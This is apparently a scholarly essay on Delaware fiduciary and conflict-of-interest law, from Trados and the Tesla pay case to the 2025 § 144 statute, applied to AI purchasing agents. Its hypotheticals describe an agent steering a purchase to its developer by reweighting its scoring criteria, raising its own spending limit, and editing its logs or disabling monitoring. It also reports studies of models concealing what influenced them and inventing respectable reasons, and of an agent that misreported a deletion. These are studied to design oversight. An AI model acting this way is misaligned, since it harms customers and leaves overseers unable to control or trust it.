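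In *Trados*, Laster, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, found the sale of a software company entirely fair even though the process was poor and the common stockholders got nothing. At least six of the seven directors had a conflict, and the board never seriously considered the common stockholders' interests. The managers received $7.8 million from a bonus plan that rewarded them for completing a sale. Without the plan, the common stockholders would have received $2.1 million. But the preferred stockholders had first claim on the proceeds of any sale, and their claim grew by 8% a year, faster than the company could realistically grow. The common stock had therefore been worth nothing before the sale, which made it fair for its holders to receive nothing.

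*Trados* works reasonably well for a company that is sold once, but it would work less well for an AI agent, which will repeat its process. An agent that never checks any seller except its developer may get a fair price in March, when the developer happens to be cheapest, and overpay for the rest of the year. A reviewer could accept the March purchase as fair and still correct the agent's process.

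Even in Delaware, a court may not uphold a deal just because the price was fair. Sidley's *When Even "Entirely Fair" Is Not Enough* describes *Coster v. UIP*, a 2021 decision about a stock sale that the trial court had found entirely fair. The company's two owners each held half the votes and could not agree on a board. The directors sold some stock to a longtime employee, which broke the deadlock and took away one owner's power to block decisions. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that the price was fair but sent the case back because the trial judge had not examined why the board made the sale. The sale eventually survived that review too, but the case shows that a transaction at a fair price can still take away someone's control, which the price does not measure.

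### The Tesla pay case

The largest recent fairness dispute in Delaware concerned Elon Musk's pay. In 2018 Tesla promised Musk stock options in twelve installments, each covering 1% of its shares, if it met a series of ambitious targets for its market value and operations. Tesla had met them all by early 2023, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s 2018 Pay Package* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025). The board and a majority of the disinterested stockholders had approved the plan.

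A stockholder sued anyway, and in *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024) the Court of Chancery canceled the options. According to O'Connell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Tesla Compensation Package* (2025), the court found that Musk was Tesla's controlling stockholder and had failed to prove that the plan, initially valued at around $56 billion, was fair. Musk then owned 21.9% of Tesla, which would put him below the one-third floor in the 2025 statute. In finding that he had control, the court relied on his influence over the people negotiating for Tesla, who included his former divorce lawyer. It also found that the stockholders had voted without knowing about these ties.

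Musk's side argued that the price was fair because stockholders had become enormously richer. The court asked whether Tesla had needed the plan to get those results. Musk's existing shares gained about $11 billion for every $50 billion rise in Tesla's value, and he had no plans to leave. If he would have done the same work without the plan, Tesla had paid billions for nothing. A good outcome is usually not enough to show that a price was fair, because we rarely know what would have happened without the deal.

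In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the options without deciding whether they were fair. Morris James (2026) quotes the court as saying the justices had "varying views" on liability. They held only that canceling the plan was the wrong remedy, which Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) describes as the narrowest of three possible routes. Cancellation is supposed to return both sides to where they started. *Delaware Supreme Court Reinstates Musk's Tesla Compensation Package* (2025) explains that this was impossible because Musk had already done six years of work, and that the court thought it inequitable to leave him unpaid. The stockholder who had sued got $1 in damages (Bell, Kristy and Grasso, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission of Elon Musk’s 2018*).

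Even a plaintiff who persuades a trial court that a deal was unfair may get almost nothing if the deal is hard to unwind. Many purchases by AI agents are also hard to unwind, on a smaller scale. A company cannot return a year of software it has already used, though it can ask for a partial refund. Some of an agent's other actions would be harder to reverse or put a price on.

### A $52,000 purchase

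Suppose an AI agent buys software for a company that wants to transcribe its sales calls. The agent's developer sells a transcription service for $52,000 a year, and two other sellers make comparable offers at $49,000 and $47,000. The agent buys from its developer. The company could cancel the contract under the flat ban without proving anything else, but under fairness review the developer could try to show that the purchase was fair.

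To judge the dealing, a reviewer would first check the log to see whether the agent gave the other sellers a real chance. For example, the agent might have sent the developer a full description of the company's needs and asked for a custom quote, but only looked up the others' standard prices. The reviewer could also use the log to check what the agent told each seller. If the agent told the developer's sales department that the company had budgeted $55,000, it made the same kind of mistake as Arledge and Chitiea, who used UOP's information for the buyer's benefit.

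The reviewer would also look for changes to the criteria after the bids arrived. Suppose the agent planned to score each service out of ten, weighting price and accuracy equally. The developer's service scored 7.0, the $47,000 service 8.0 and the $49,000 service 8.5. The agent then added a criterion, fit with the company's existing software, with 40% of the weight, and gave the developer's service 10 for fit and the others 5 each. The developer's total rose to 8.2, while the others fell to 6.8 and 7.1. The change may be innocent, since buyers often discover what they need by reading the offers, but it deserves a close look because it moved the developer's service from last place to first.

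Finally, the reviewer would check whether the agent disclosed the tie. A manager who approved "the best-scoring transcription service, $52,000" did not know that the agent had chosen its own maker's product or that the scoring had changed.

None of this establishes the right price. The developer's service cost $5,000 more than the cheapest offer, but many sensible buyers don't choose the cheapest. A better test is to ask what the agent would have chosen if it had no tie to the developer.

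The developer should have to answer that question, for much the same reason that Signal had to prove its merger was fair. The developer knows how it trained the agent and what instructions it gave, while the customer knows neither. If records are missing, the reviewer should resolve doubts against the developer, because otherwise it could protect itself by keeping no logs. Langbein notes that courts already do this to trustees who keep poor accounts.

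### Rerunning the choice without the tie

No court could rerun Tesla's history without the pay plan, but a reviewer with good records can replay the transcription purchase, like the $450 one. The reviewer would remove any mention of the developer's commercial interests from the instructions, replace the sellers' names with neutral labels, and compare the results with replays of the unmodified agent. With 100 runs of each, the results might look like this:

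| Offer | Choices by the agent as deployed | Choices with the tie removed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, $52,000 | 81 | 14 |
| Other seller, $49,000 | 12 | 61 |
| Other seller, $47,000 | 7 | 25 |
| Average price paid | $51,290 | $48,920 |

The tie clearly made a difference, and the company overpaid by about $3,080 compared with the average choice of an agent without the tie. If the modified agent had still chosen the developer 78 times out of 100, the developer would have good evidence that the purchase was fair, even though it wasn't the cheapest. The reruns would also help evaluate the suspicious new criterion, fit with existing software. If the modified agent often adds it after seeing the bids, the original agent probably had a legitimate reason to do so.

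Removing the tie may be difficult. Deleting a name from the prompt could remove the sort of favoritism that Lehr and colleagues found. But training could also have taught an agent to prefer its developer's products, and deleting instructions would not remove that preference. Hiding the sellers' names would help only if the agent could not recognize the developer's product from its description. It would also hide information the agent could legitimately use, such as a seller's history of security breaches. A reviewer could give the same task to models from other developers, but these might favor their own makers' products or be better or worse at shopping.

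If the reruns begin with the three offers already received, they can't show that the agent ignored a fourth seller at $44,000. Starting the reruns before the search would fix this, but the reviewer would need to know what the other sellers would have offered at the time.

The tie may also have affected the offers themselves, which is a more basic problem. The developer may have asked for $52,000 because it expected its own agent to accept. A buyer without the tie might have bargained the developer down to $46,000. A reviewer who only chose again among the original offers would miss this, just as comparing $21 with UOP's market price would not show what price outside directors could have obtained if they had seen the study. The reviewer could simulate the negotiation, but would have to guess how low the developer would have gone. The developer's prices for similar customers who don't use its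 agent would probably be better evidence.

The method works best for standard products with several sellers and public prices, and badly for custom software that only the developer offers, because the modified agent has nothing else to choose. For purchases like that, getting someone's approval beforehand would be safer than relying on proving fairness later.

### Which actions should get a fairness defense

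A fairness defense should usually be available when an agent deals with its developer. The developer's service may work better with the customer's other software, or it may be cheaper. If the developer had offered transcription for $45,000, a flat ban would have cost the company $2,000. The reviewer can also compare the developer's price with other sellers' prices. Langbein's argument works well here because the records are good and many conflicted deals benefit the customer.

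The fairness defense can also cover some transactions that benefit the agent itself, such as buying it more computing power or renewing its license. Computing power has a market price, and the company can compare the renewal price with the price of competing agents. The conflict may be serious, but a reviewer can still estimate what the company got for its money.

Fairness is much harder to define when an agent changes its own permissions or logs without authorization. Suppose an agent that can place orders up to $10,000 raises its own limit to $100,000 to buy equipment before a discount expires, and saves the company $3,000. The equipment was a good buy, but nobody sells purchasing limits to AI agents, so the power the agent took has no market price. The company now bears the risk that the agent will misuse that power later. As in the stock sale in *Coster*, the price can be fair even though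 someone loses control. Rerunning the decision might show whether the agent would raise its limit again, but not what the higher limit was worth.

Changes to logs are worse, because they damage the evidence that a fairness review depends on. Langbein argues against the ban because modern courts can find out what happened. A reviewer whose agent has edited its own records may be unable to, like a Chancery judge in 1800, and should be as suspicious. Langbein accepts that a ban is right when a conflict creates perverse incentives that are hard to detect, as when athletes bet on their own team's games. Corporate law has also kept at least one flat ban. H2O notes that public companies may not lend to their directors or officers, even at a fair interest rate.

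Leslie's point about asking first is also strong for AI agents, because an agent can message its supervisor, while a trustee who wants a court's permission has to pay lawyers and wait. If the supervisor agrees, the change is authorized and the ban doesn't apply. But the authorization should be specific, as the *Anneke* court required, so an instruction to "do whatever it takes to finish by Friday" should not count as permission to turn off monitoring.

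The ban should also work differently from the one in trust law, which lets a beneficiary undo a deal afterwards. A company can lower an agent's purchasing limit again, but it can't recover a log the agent has deleted or reliably undo everything the agent did unobserved. The Tesla case shows how little a court can do once later events have made a deal hard to undo. It would be better to build the system so that the agent can't make such changes, for instance by storing its logs on a machine it can't alter.

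A ban this strict will sometimes do harm. Langbein describes an Illinois trustee, Colbrook, who was already renting the trust's farmland when its owner died fifteen days before planting season. He renewed the lease to himself because he doubted he could find another tenant in time, and a court made him give up his profits from the crop. An AI agent might find at three in the morning that old logs have filled a disk and shut down the company's online store. Deleting them would restore sales at once, but under the ban the agent would have to wake someone first. If this happens often, the company can authorize a specific exception in advance, such as moving old logs to another disk without deleting them.

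## Clearing a conflict under Delaware law

Proving that a deal was fair can take years, and the defendants may lose anyway. Delaware law also lets them protect a conflicted deal through cleansing, which means disclosing the conflict and letting people with no stake in the deal decide whether it goes ahead. In the 1960s, cleansing did little more than keep a contract from being void. Since March 2025, it has been able to stop a court from awarding damages or canceling the deal, even if the price was unfair.

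### Approval by directors without a stake

The original § 144 of Delaware's corporation law, passed in 1967, relaxed the old ban on contracts between a company and its directors. A director's involvement did not void a contract if informed, disinterested directors or informed stockholders had approved it in good faith, or if the contract was fair. But a stockholder could still sue the director for disloyalty.

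In *Fliegler v. Lawrence* (1976), the leaders of a mining company had it issue 800,000 shares to buy another company, which they largely owned. The stockholders approved, but the leaders cast most of the votes in favor. The Delaware Supreme Court held that § 144 merely removed the "cloud" of an interested director, and that the leaders still had to prove the deal was fair, which they did.

Approval counted for more when it came from people with no stake in the deal. In *Benihana of Tokyo v. Benihana* (2006), a restaurant chain needed money for renovations. One of its directors, John Abdo, negotiated the purchase of $20 million of its preferred stock on behalf of BFC Financial, where he was also a director. A company that held about half of the chain's common stock sued because the new shares would dilute its control. It complained that nobody had explicitly told the other directors that Abdo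 had negotiated for BFC.

The Delaware Supreme Court thought the other directors knew that Abdo represented BFC, since he had presented its proposal to them himself. Because they had no stake in the deal, the court applied the business judgment rule and did not make Abdo prove that the terms were fair. It also checked that he had not used the company's confidential information against it or controlled the other directors' decision.

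### Controlling stockholders

Directors with no stake in a deal may still hesitate to refuse a stockholder who can replace them. In *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems* (1994), Alcatel owned 43.3% of Lynch, and one of its representatives had told the other directors that they had to do what Alcatel said. When Alcatel tried to buy the remaining shares, a committee of independent directors turned down its first offers. The committee gave in after Alcatel offered $15.50 a share and told it that Alcatel was ready to make a hostile bid at a lower price.

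The Delaware Supreme Court held that in such a buyout, approval by an independent committee or by a majority of the minority stockholders could only shift the burden of proof. The plaintiff would then have to prove that the deal was unfair, but the court would still examine its fairness. Alcatel didn't get even that much help, because the committee had never had any real power to say no. (Alcatel later proved that the deal was fair.)

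Under this rule, controlling stockholders gained little by offering both a committee and a vote. *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014) gave them a reason to offer both. Ronald Perelman's holding company owned 43% of M&F Worldwide and offered $24 a share for the rest. It promised from the start not to proceed without approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the other stockholders. The committee bargained the price up to $25, and holders of about 65% of the minority's shares voted in favor.

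The Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule, reasoning that the committee and the stockholder vote together made the buyout resemble a sale to a stranger, in which a board bargains and the stockholders then accept or reject the result. The committee had to be independent, free to choose its own advisers, able to reject the buyout definitively, and careful in negotiating the price. The vote had to be informed and uncoerced.

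A year later, *Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings* dealt with companies that have no conflicted controlling stockholder. KKR was buying a finance company that one of its affiliates managed, but KKR owned less than 1% of the stock, and the court found that it did not control the company. Without a conflicted controller, an informed, uncoerced vote by the disinterested stockholders was enough to restore the business judgment rule, so a plaintiff could win only by proving waste.

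*In re Match Group* (2024) made it much harder for controlling stockholders to clear a conflict. IAC controlled Match Group, which owns Tinder, and the two companies separated in 2020 on terms that allegedly favored IAC. A three-person committee and a majority of the minority stockholders had approved the terms, but one committee member had been a senior executive at IAC.

The Delaware Supreme Court held that any deal giving a controlling stockholder a benefit the others did not share needed both safeguards for courts to defer to it, and that every member of the committee had to be independent. It rejected IAC's arguments that the double requirement applied only to buyouts and that an independent majority on the committee was enough. A company that rented an office from its controlling stockholder would therefore need a vote of the other stockholders, or risk a trial over whether the rent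 was fair.

### The 2025 statute

Less than a year after *Match*, Delaware's legislature rewrote § 144 through Senate Bill 21. Tesla had already moved its incorporation to Texas after the first ruling on Musk's pay. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), many people saw the bill as an effort to keep companies that were thinking of leaving.

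| Kind of deal | Approval that earned deference after *Match* | Approval that protects the deal since March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| With a director or officer | Disinterested directors or stockholders | Disinterested directors or stockholders |
| With a controlling stockholder, in most cases | An independent committee and the minority stockholders | A committee or the disinterested stockholders |
| A controlling stockholder's buyout that takes the company private | An independent committee and the minority stockholders | A committee and the disinterested stockholders |

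Defendants who skip these approvals, or obtain them improperly, can still defend the deal by proving that it was fair. The Delaware Code does not define fairness for this purpose, so courts will presumably keep examining both how the deal was made and its price.

Section 144(a) covers directors and officers. If they rely on approval by the board or a committee, all its members must know the material facts about the conflict and the deal, including any part the conflicted person played in starting or negotiating the deal. A majority of the disinterested directors must then vote in favor. If most of the board has a conflict, the decision must go through a committee of at least two directors, each of whom the board has determined to be disinterested. Alternatively, the disinterested stockholders can approve the deal, or ratify it later, in an informed, uncoerced vote.

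Under § 144(b), a committee considering a controlling stockholder's deal must have the express power to reject it and to either negotiate it or oversee the negotiations. The committee must also have at least two members whom the board has determined to be disinterested. Unlike in *Match*, one member's undisclosed tie doesn't necessarily spoil the approval, because the statute requires approval by a majority of the members who are in fact disinterested. On a three-person committee with one conflicted member, both of the others would have to vote yes.

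The rules for stockholder votes also became easier to satisfy. Perelman's company had to accept the vote as a condition from the start, but the statute only requires the condition to be in place when the company submits the deal to its stockholders. A majority of the votes cast is now enough, whereas Perelman needed a majority of all the minority's shares. If the minority owns 10 million shares and the owners of 6 million vote, a deal can pass with 3.1 million votes in favor, when Perelman would have needed more than 5 million.

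Section 144(c) keeps the double requirement for deals that take a company private. These deals are perhaps the most dangerous for minority shareholders, who have to give up their shares and so can't wait for the company to recover.

Cleansing also has a stronger effect than it did under the case law, where it restored the business judgment rule. The statute directly bars damages and equitable relief, such as an order canceling the deal, for a breach of fiduciary duty. The main check on approval by directors is that they must act "in good faith and without gross negligence." Stockholders' remaining protection depends largely on how closely judges examine whether directors met that condition.

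The statute also exempts controlling stockholders from damages for mere carelessness. It preserves some other claims, including requests for a court order when a company has violated its bylaws and lawsuits against outsiders who knowingly help directors breach their duties.

### The constitutional challenge

Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder of Clearway Energy, soon tested the statute. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Chancery Court of Delaware Granted Certification of Questions of Law* (2025) sets out the undisputed facts. In April 2024, Clearway had completed an asset purchase from its majority stockholder, for more than $100 million according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. A committee of directors had approved the purchase, and the board had determined that the committee's members were independent under New York Stock Exchange rules. The stockholders had not voted on it.

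Under *Match*, the committee's approval could only have shifted the burden of proof to Rutledge, who could still have tried to show that the price was unfair. Under the new statute, that approval might end his case. He sued on May 6, 2025, six weeks after the law passed, and argued that it was unconstitutional.

The Court of Chancery asked the Delaware Supreme Court whether the legislature had unlawfully taken away Chancery's powers by ruling out remedies for cleansed deals, and whether the legislature could apply the new rules to deals made before the law passed. The statute exempted only lawsuits that were pending or finished by February 17, 2025, the day the bill was introduced.

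Rutledge relied on Delaware's constitution, which protects the Court of Chancery's power to hear claims in equity, the body of law that includes fiduciary duties. In *DuPont v. DuPont* (1951), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the legislature could not reduce this power unless another court could give an equivalent remedy. Rutledge argued that a court loses the important part of this power when it has no remedy to give.

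On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute. As Cooley explains, the court distinguished *DuPont* because the statute in that case had moved a kind of claim to the Family Court. Rutledge's claim was still before the Court of Chancery, which would decide whether the deal met the statute's conditions. The statute had changed the standard of review, and the justices considered making that change part of the legislature's role.

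The court also pointed to older laws that deny stockholders some remedies. Richards Layton's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144’s Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026) mentions two. One lets a company's charter waive liability for carelessness, and the other lets a stockholder who owns 90% of a company buy out the rest without a vote, leaving them only the right to have a court appraise their shares. If Rutledge had been right, these laws would have been in doubt too.

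The court found that the legislature had clearly expressed its intention to cover past deals. It thought it "highly questionable" that stockholders have a vested right to particular remedies. Even if they do, an economic law of this kind need only be reasonably related to a legitimate aim. The court did not decide whether Clearway's committee had met the statute's conditions, so Rutledge could still try to show that it hadn't.

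The claims the statute preserves may be less useful than they look. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware’s Revised DGCL § 144* (2026) warns that stockholders who seek a court order may have to post a bond, and that a large enough bond would make their right to seek the order worthless.

### The dispute over predictability

Eight legal academics supported Rutledge in *Brief of Amici Curiae Corporate Law Academics in Support of Appellant* (Alon-Beck, An and colleagues, 2025). They argued that judges need equity because managers can find ways around any fixed list of rules. They cited *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971), in which directors used a legal power to move the date of a stockholder meeting, leaving their opponents less time to campaign. The Delaware Supreme Court stopped the directors, ruling that an unfair act is not permissible just because the law makes it possible.

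Alon-Beck and colleagues' best example is the *Southern Peru* case. A controlling stockholder proposed that the company buy his private mining business for $3.1 billion, and a committee of independent directors worked hard to justify roughly that price. The Court of Chancery found the deal unfair and awarded $1.26 billion plus interest. The judge blamed a "controlled mindset" that can affect even directors acting in good faith. Alon-Beck and colleagues think the committee's approval would probably have defeated the claim under the new statute. That seems right, unless the plaintiffs could have shown that the committee was reckless as well as weak.

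Alon-Beck and colleagues' example of CytoDyn is less convincing. The company's executives removed several independent directors and then got the board to approve stock options worth about 40% of the company's equity, timed to gain value from upcoming news. A settlement canceled about 80% of the challenged awards. Alon-Beck and colleagues suggest that executives could now protect such a scheme by adding one independent director and getting that person's approval. But when a majority of the board is conflicted, approval must come from a committee of at least two disinterested directors, acting in good faith and without gross negligence. Executives who choose the committee could still find two agreeable people.

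The brief also cites a study by Khoo and Tallarita of how stock prices reacted to the bill. The 1,000 largest Delaware companies lost over $700 billion in value just after the bill was announced, but prices had not changed significantly after *Match*. Khoo and Tallarita acknowledge that they cannot be sure the bill caused the loss, and the brief includes the same caveat. Other news can move prices in the same few days, so the drop is a reason for concern but not proof that investors thought the bill harmful.

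The bill's supporters mostly argued that companies need to know what the law requires of them. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, praised its "clarity and predictability." Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the statute for the state, adds that businesses and officials feared companies would leave for other states and Delaware would lose the fees they pay.

Alon-Beck and colleagues answer that investors need predictability too, meaning they need to know that courts will reject exploitative deals whatever form they take. They also note that the rewritten section grew from about 280 words to about 2,200, with many undefined terms that judges will have to interpret. But a board planning a routine deal with a controlling stockholder can now read which steps will protect it, and it would learn much less from a promise that courts will stop unfair deals. The drawback is that some deals like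 *Southern Peru* will probably survive.

### How courts have applied the statute

The Court of Chancery first interpreted the new § 144 in *Ayers v. Foley* in June 2026. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption* (2026) describes a challenge to a $50 million stock award for a financial company's founder and chairman and to the pay the directors had given themselves. The court dismissed some claims and let others continue.

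The Delaware Court of Chancery's first decision on the amended Section 144 mainly extended the statute's presumption that directors who meet a stock exchange's independence rules are disinterested. The presumption also applies when a court decides whether a stockholder may sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board (Ra, 2026, *Chancery Provides First Interpretation of Recently Amended DGCL Section 144*). It can therefore block a lawsuit even if nobody has tried to clear the conflict.

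Two months later, the court was more skeptical of directors in *Dodiya v. Franklin* (2026), a case about the sale of the sweetener company Whole Earth Brands. The judge, Lori Will, had to assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations were true, and they may turn out to be wrong.

Michael Franklin became Whole Earth's interim chief executive in January 2023. Ten days later he secretly sent his father's investment firm a confidential report that valued the company at $9.73 a share, when the stock traded at $3.84. His father, Martin Franklin, bought millions of shares through a company called Sababa, which in June offered $4.00 a share for the rest. The board asked Michael Franklin to promise in writing not to share confidential information or take part in the sale. He refused, and the board put him on leave. Lawyers investigated the leak without interviewing him or collecting his documents.

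He resigned as chief executive in October but stayed on the board. Although the directors knew about the leak by then, the company sent him a packet of confidential material, and he sat in on an update about his father's offer. A committee recommended selling to Sababa for $4.875 a share, and the board agreed. The committee had kept minutes for only two of its twenty meetings, and its own adviser had estimated the company's value at a midpoint of $7.80 a share.

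Sababa owned 19.8% of the stock, below the one-third minimum for a controlling stockholder, so the court applied the rules for directors and officers. The defendants could have protected themselves with either the board's approval or the stockholders' vote, and they claimed to have both.

The defendants won on independence. The court found four of the seven directors disinterested, including two whose ties the plaintiff had challenged. One had earned at least $12 million working for the executive chairman, Irwin Simon, who had a $1.4 million consulting deal tied to the sale, but the director's job with Simon had ended ten years earlier. The other had received more than $2 million for serving on the board of a company founded by Martin Franklin. That came to about $169,000 a year, an ordinary director's fee, and the plaintiff had not explained why the money mattered to that director personally.

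The board's approval still failed because of how the directors had behaved. Will held that good faith and the absence of gross negligence are separate conditions, since directors can mean well and still be reckless. She also held that both conditions apply to how directors inform themselves, deliberate and negotiate, as well as to the final vote. Poor control of information would ordinarily be simple negligence, but these directors had given secrets about the sale to someone who had already leaked to the buyer and refused to promise not to do it again.

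Unaffiliated stockholders had approved the sale by about 26 million votes to 180,000. But the company had told stockholders that it gave Michael Franklin no information about the sale process. A false statement makes a vote uninformed if a reasonable stockholder would probably have considered the truth important. The plaintiff did not have to show that the truth would have changed anyone's vote.

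Although the statute's protection did not apply, the court dismissed the claims against the disinterested directors, because the charter freed them from damages for gross negligence and the plaintiff had not alleged that they acted in bad faith. Only Michael Franklin and Simon still had to defend themselves. Goodwin's *When the Safe Harbor Is Not Safe* (2026) takes the decision as a warning that a vote by disinterested directors is not just a formality.

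The warning may not apply widely. *Takeover Statutes* (2026), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, doubts that lawyers can learn much about an ordinary sale from such extreme facts. A committee could keep better minutes, exclude the buyer's son from its briefings, and still accept a poor price. *Dodiya* gives stockholders little help if the committee's members were merely too deferential, as in *Southern Peru*.

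### What each safeguard is for

The conditions that judges and legislators attach to approval guard against different ways in which it can be worthless.

The people who approve a deal need to know about both the conflict and the deal itself. Unless they know about the conflict, they have no reason to be suspicious, but they also need enough facts to judge the price. UOP's outside directors, for instance, knew about Signal's conflict but had never seen Signal's study of the price. Formal disclosure is unnecessary if the people approving the deal already know the facts, as in *Benihana*. But telling only the board about a conflict doesn't make a stockholder vote informed, because the stockholders are the ones deciding.

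If the people approving a deal gain nothing from it personally, their approval is some evidence that it is good for the company. A test of independence that is both accurate and practical is hard to find. The stock exchange's rules are easy to apply but may miss an old friendship or a sense of gratitude, while a court that investigates every tie will take much longer and its decisions will be harder to predict.

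The power to refuse matters because a committee that can only bargain will tend to accept the least bad offer. Lynch's committee was independent and knew what Alcatel wanted, but its approval showed only that it preferred $15.50 to something worse. The statute therefore requires the board to give the committee this power expressly. Even a written power may not be enough if directors are afraid to use it, which was roughly the problem in *Southern Peru*.

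Stockholders can always legally vote no, but their approval means little if someone has made refusing too unpleasant. In *In re Saba Software* (2017), a software company had failed to correct its accounts, and regulators had ended the registration of its stock. Its stockholders could accept a low price in a merger or keep shares they could hardly sell. The Court of Chancery found it plausible that they had approved the merger for reasons unrelated to its merits, and it refused to treat their vote as cleansing.

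Timing matters because a controlling stockholder can use a safeguard as a bargaining chip. Suppose the committee wants $28 a share and the controlling stockholder offers $25. If the deal doesn't yet depend on a vote of the minority, he can offer to add one if the committee accepts his price, and the minority would then get less money in exchange for its own protection. In *Flood v. Synutra* (2018), the Delaware Supreme Court accepted safeguards that a buyer had left out of his first letter and added about two weeks later, because nobody had yet bargained over the price. In *Olenik v. Lodzinski* (2019), it rejected safeguards added after months of talks that had covered the companies' values.

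The 2025 statute removes much of this protection for stockholder votes. A controlling stockholder can now settle the price first and add the vote requirement just before the company submits the deal to its stockholders.

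## Disclosure and independent approval when the fiduciary is an AI agent

In the transcription example, a manager approved a $52,000 purchase without knowing that the agent had chosen its own developer's product. Under Delaware's approach, her approval would protect the deal only if she knew about that connection, had no stake in the purchase and could refuse it. These conditions suit AI agents as well as directors, but they are harder to meet with AI agents because the agent may give a misleading account of its reasons, the approver may be a copy of the same model, and a human approver may have two hundred other requests waiting.

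### Facts the company knows and reasons it may not

The company behind an agent can disclose its commissions and affiliations, because they appear in its contracts. The program that checks purchases against the register of interests can copy any match into the request for approval, so the manager sees "the seller is this agent's developer" next to the price. The agent shouldn't write this disclosure itself, since the models in Wu and colleagues' experiments usually left out the sponsorship.

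The manager would also like to know whether the tie influenced the choice. She could ask the agent, as she would ask an employee, but several experiments suggest that she shouldn't rely on the answer.

Anthropic published the best known of these in 2025. Its researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, then looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

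Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. One hint was that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer, and another was that the model had picked it in an earlier conversation. The suggested answer was always wrong. The hints changed the model's answer 10,276 times, and the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for each model ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged using stolen answer keys much more often (79.4%) than sticking with a supposed earlier answer (35.5%). Nobody tested a commission, so it is hard to say how often models would acknowledge one.

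These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but part of the difference comes from the method. Young's hints were more explicit, and DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8% in the newer study. Grading the same answers differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Where the admissions appeared matters more to someone approving a purchase. A rough keyword search found them in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Young thinks the models suppress this information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select one answer and didn't ask for their reasons. Either way, a manager who sees only the final message would miss most of the admissions, and many companies don't let customers read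 their models' private reasoning.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked models for their reasons. They inserted a sentence into the private reasoning of three open-weight models, written as if it were the model's own thought. In one example, the inserted sentence was an instruction to leave Einstein off a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models included the expected name more than 99% of the time without such a sentence, but only 7% to 44% of the time with one, depending on the model and the reason given.

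Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left out the name. The models disclosed the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of cases when it was absurd (hatred of humans), and in 14% to 71% when it was plausible (for instance, that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name). In the other cases, they tended to make up respectable reasons, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. A purchasing agent that favored its developer might similarly tell the manager that it chose the product for its excellent customer support.

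Reading the reasoning that precedes an agent's decision may not help much either. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), an AI rater tried to predict from a model's reasoning whether the model would recommend honesty or deception. The rater was right about 97% of the time when the model chose honesty but only about 53% of the time when it chose deception, roughly the same as guessing.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the planted-hint tests, arguing that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. A professor's opinion might prompt a model to reconsider the question and find a real argument, which it then reports accurately. This is a fair defense of the model's honesty, but an accurate explanation that omits the commission doesn't tell the manager what she most needs to know.

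Agents can also be wrong about simpler matters. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names, when it had only removed them from a file and still had them in its current session. They also cite research in which the computing cost of one coding task varied up to thirtyfold between runs and models underestimated their own costs. The company should get such facts from logs and bills rather than from the agent.

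The planted-hint experiments suggest a better way to learn about motives. The researchers knew a hint had mattered because they had also run the same question without it. A developer can likewise rerun a purchase without the tie, as in the transcription example, and attach the result to the request for approval.

### Whether disclosure helps the person told

Disclosure is supposed to let people discount biased advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that it can also make the advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. The 147 students who took part played either advisers or estimators and looked at six jars of coins. The advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and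 guessed how much the jar held.

Estimators guessed how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average, and always earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while the others earned more when the estimator guessed high. For some of the advisers paid for high guesses, a note in large type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

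| Advisers' incentive | Average suggestion | Average exaggeration over their own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough. According to Cain, advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

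Cain also describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answers in that direction. The warnings made no significant difference.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both explanations in further experiments. A later replication, using advice about house prices, again found that disclosure made advisers more biased. It found little or no effect on how the people they advised responded, but the replication and original results combined showed that those people ended up with less money.

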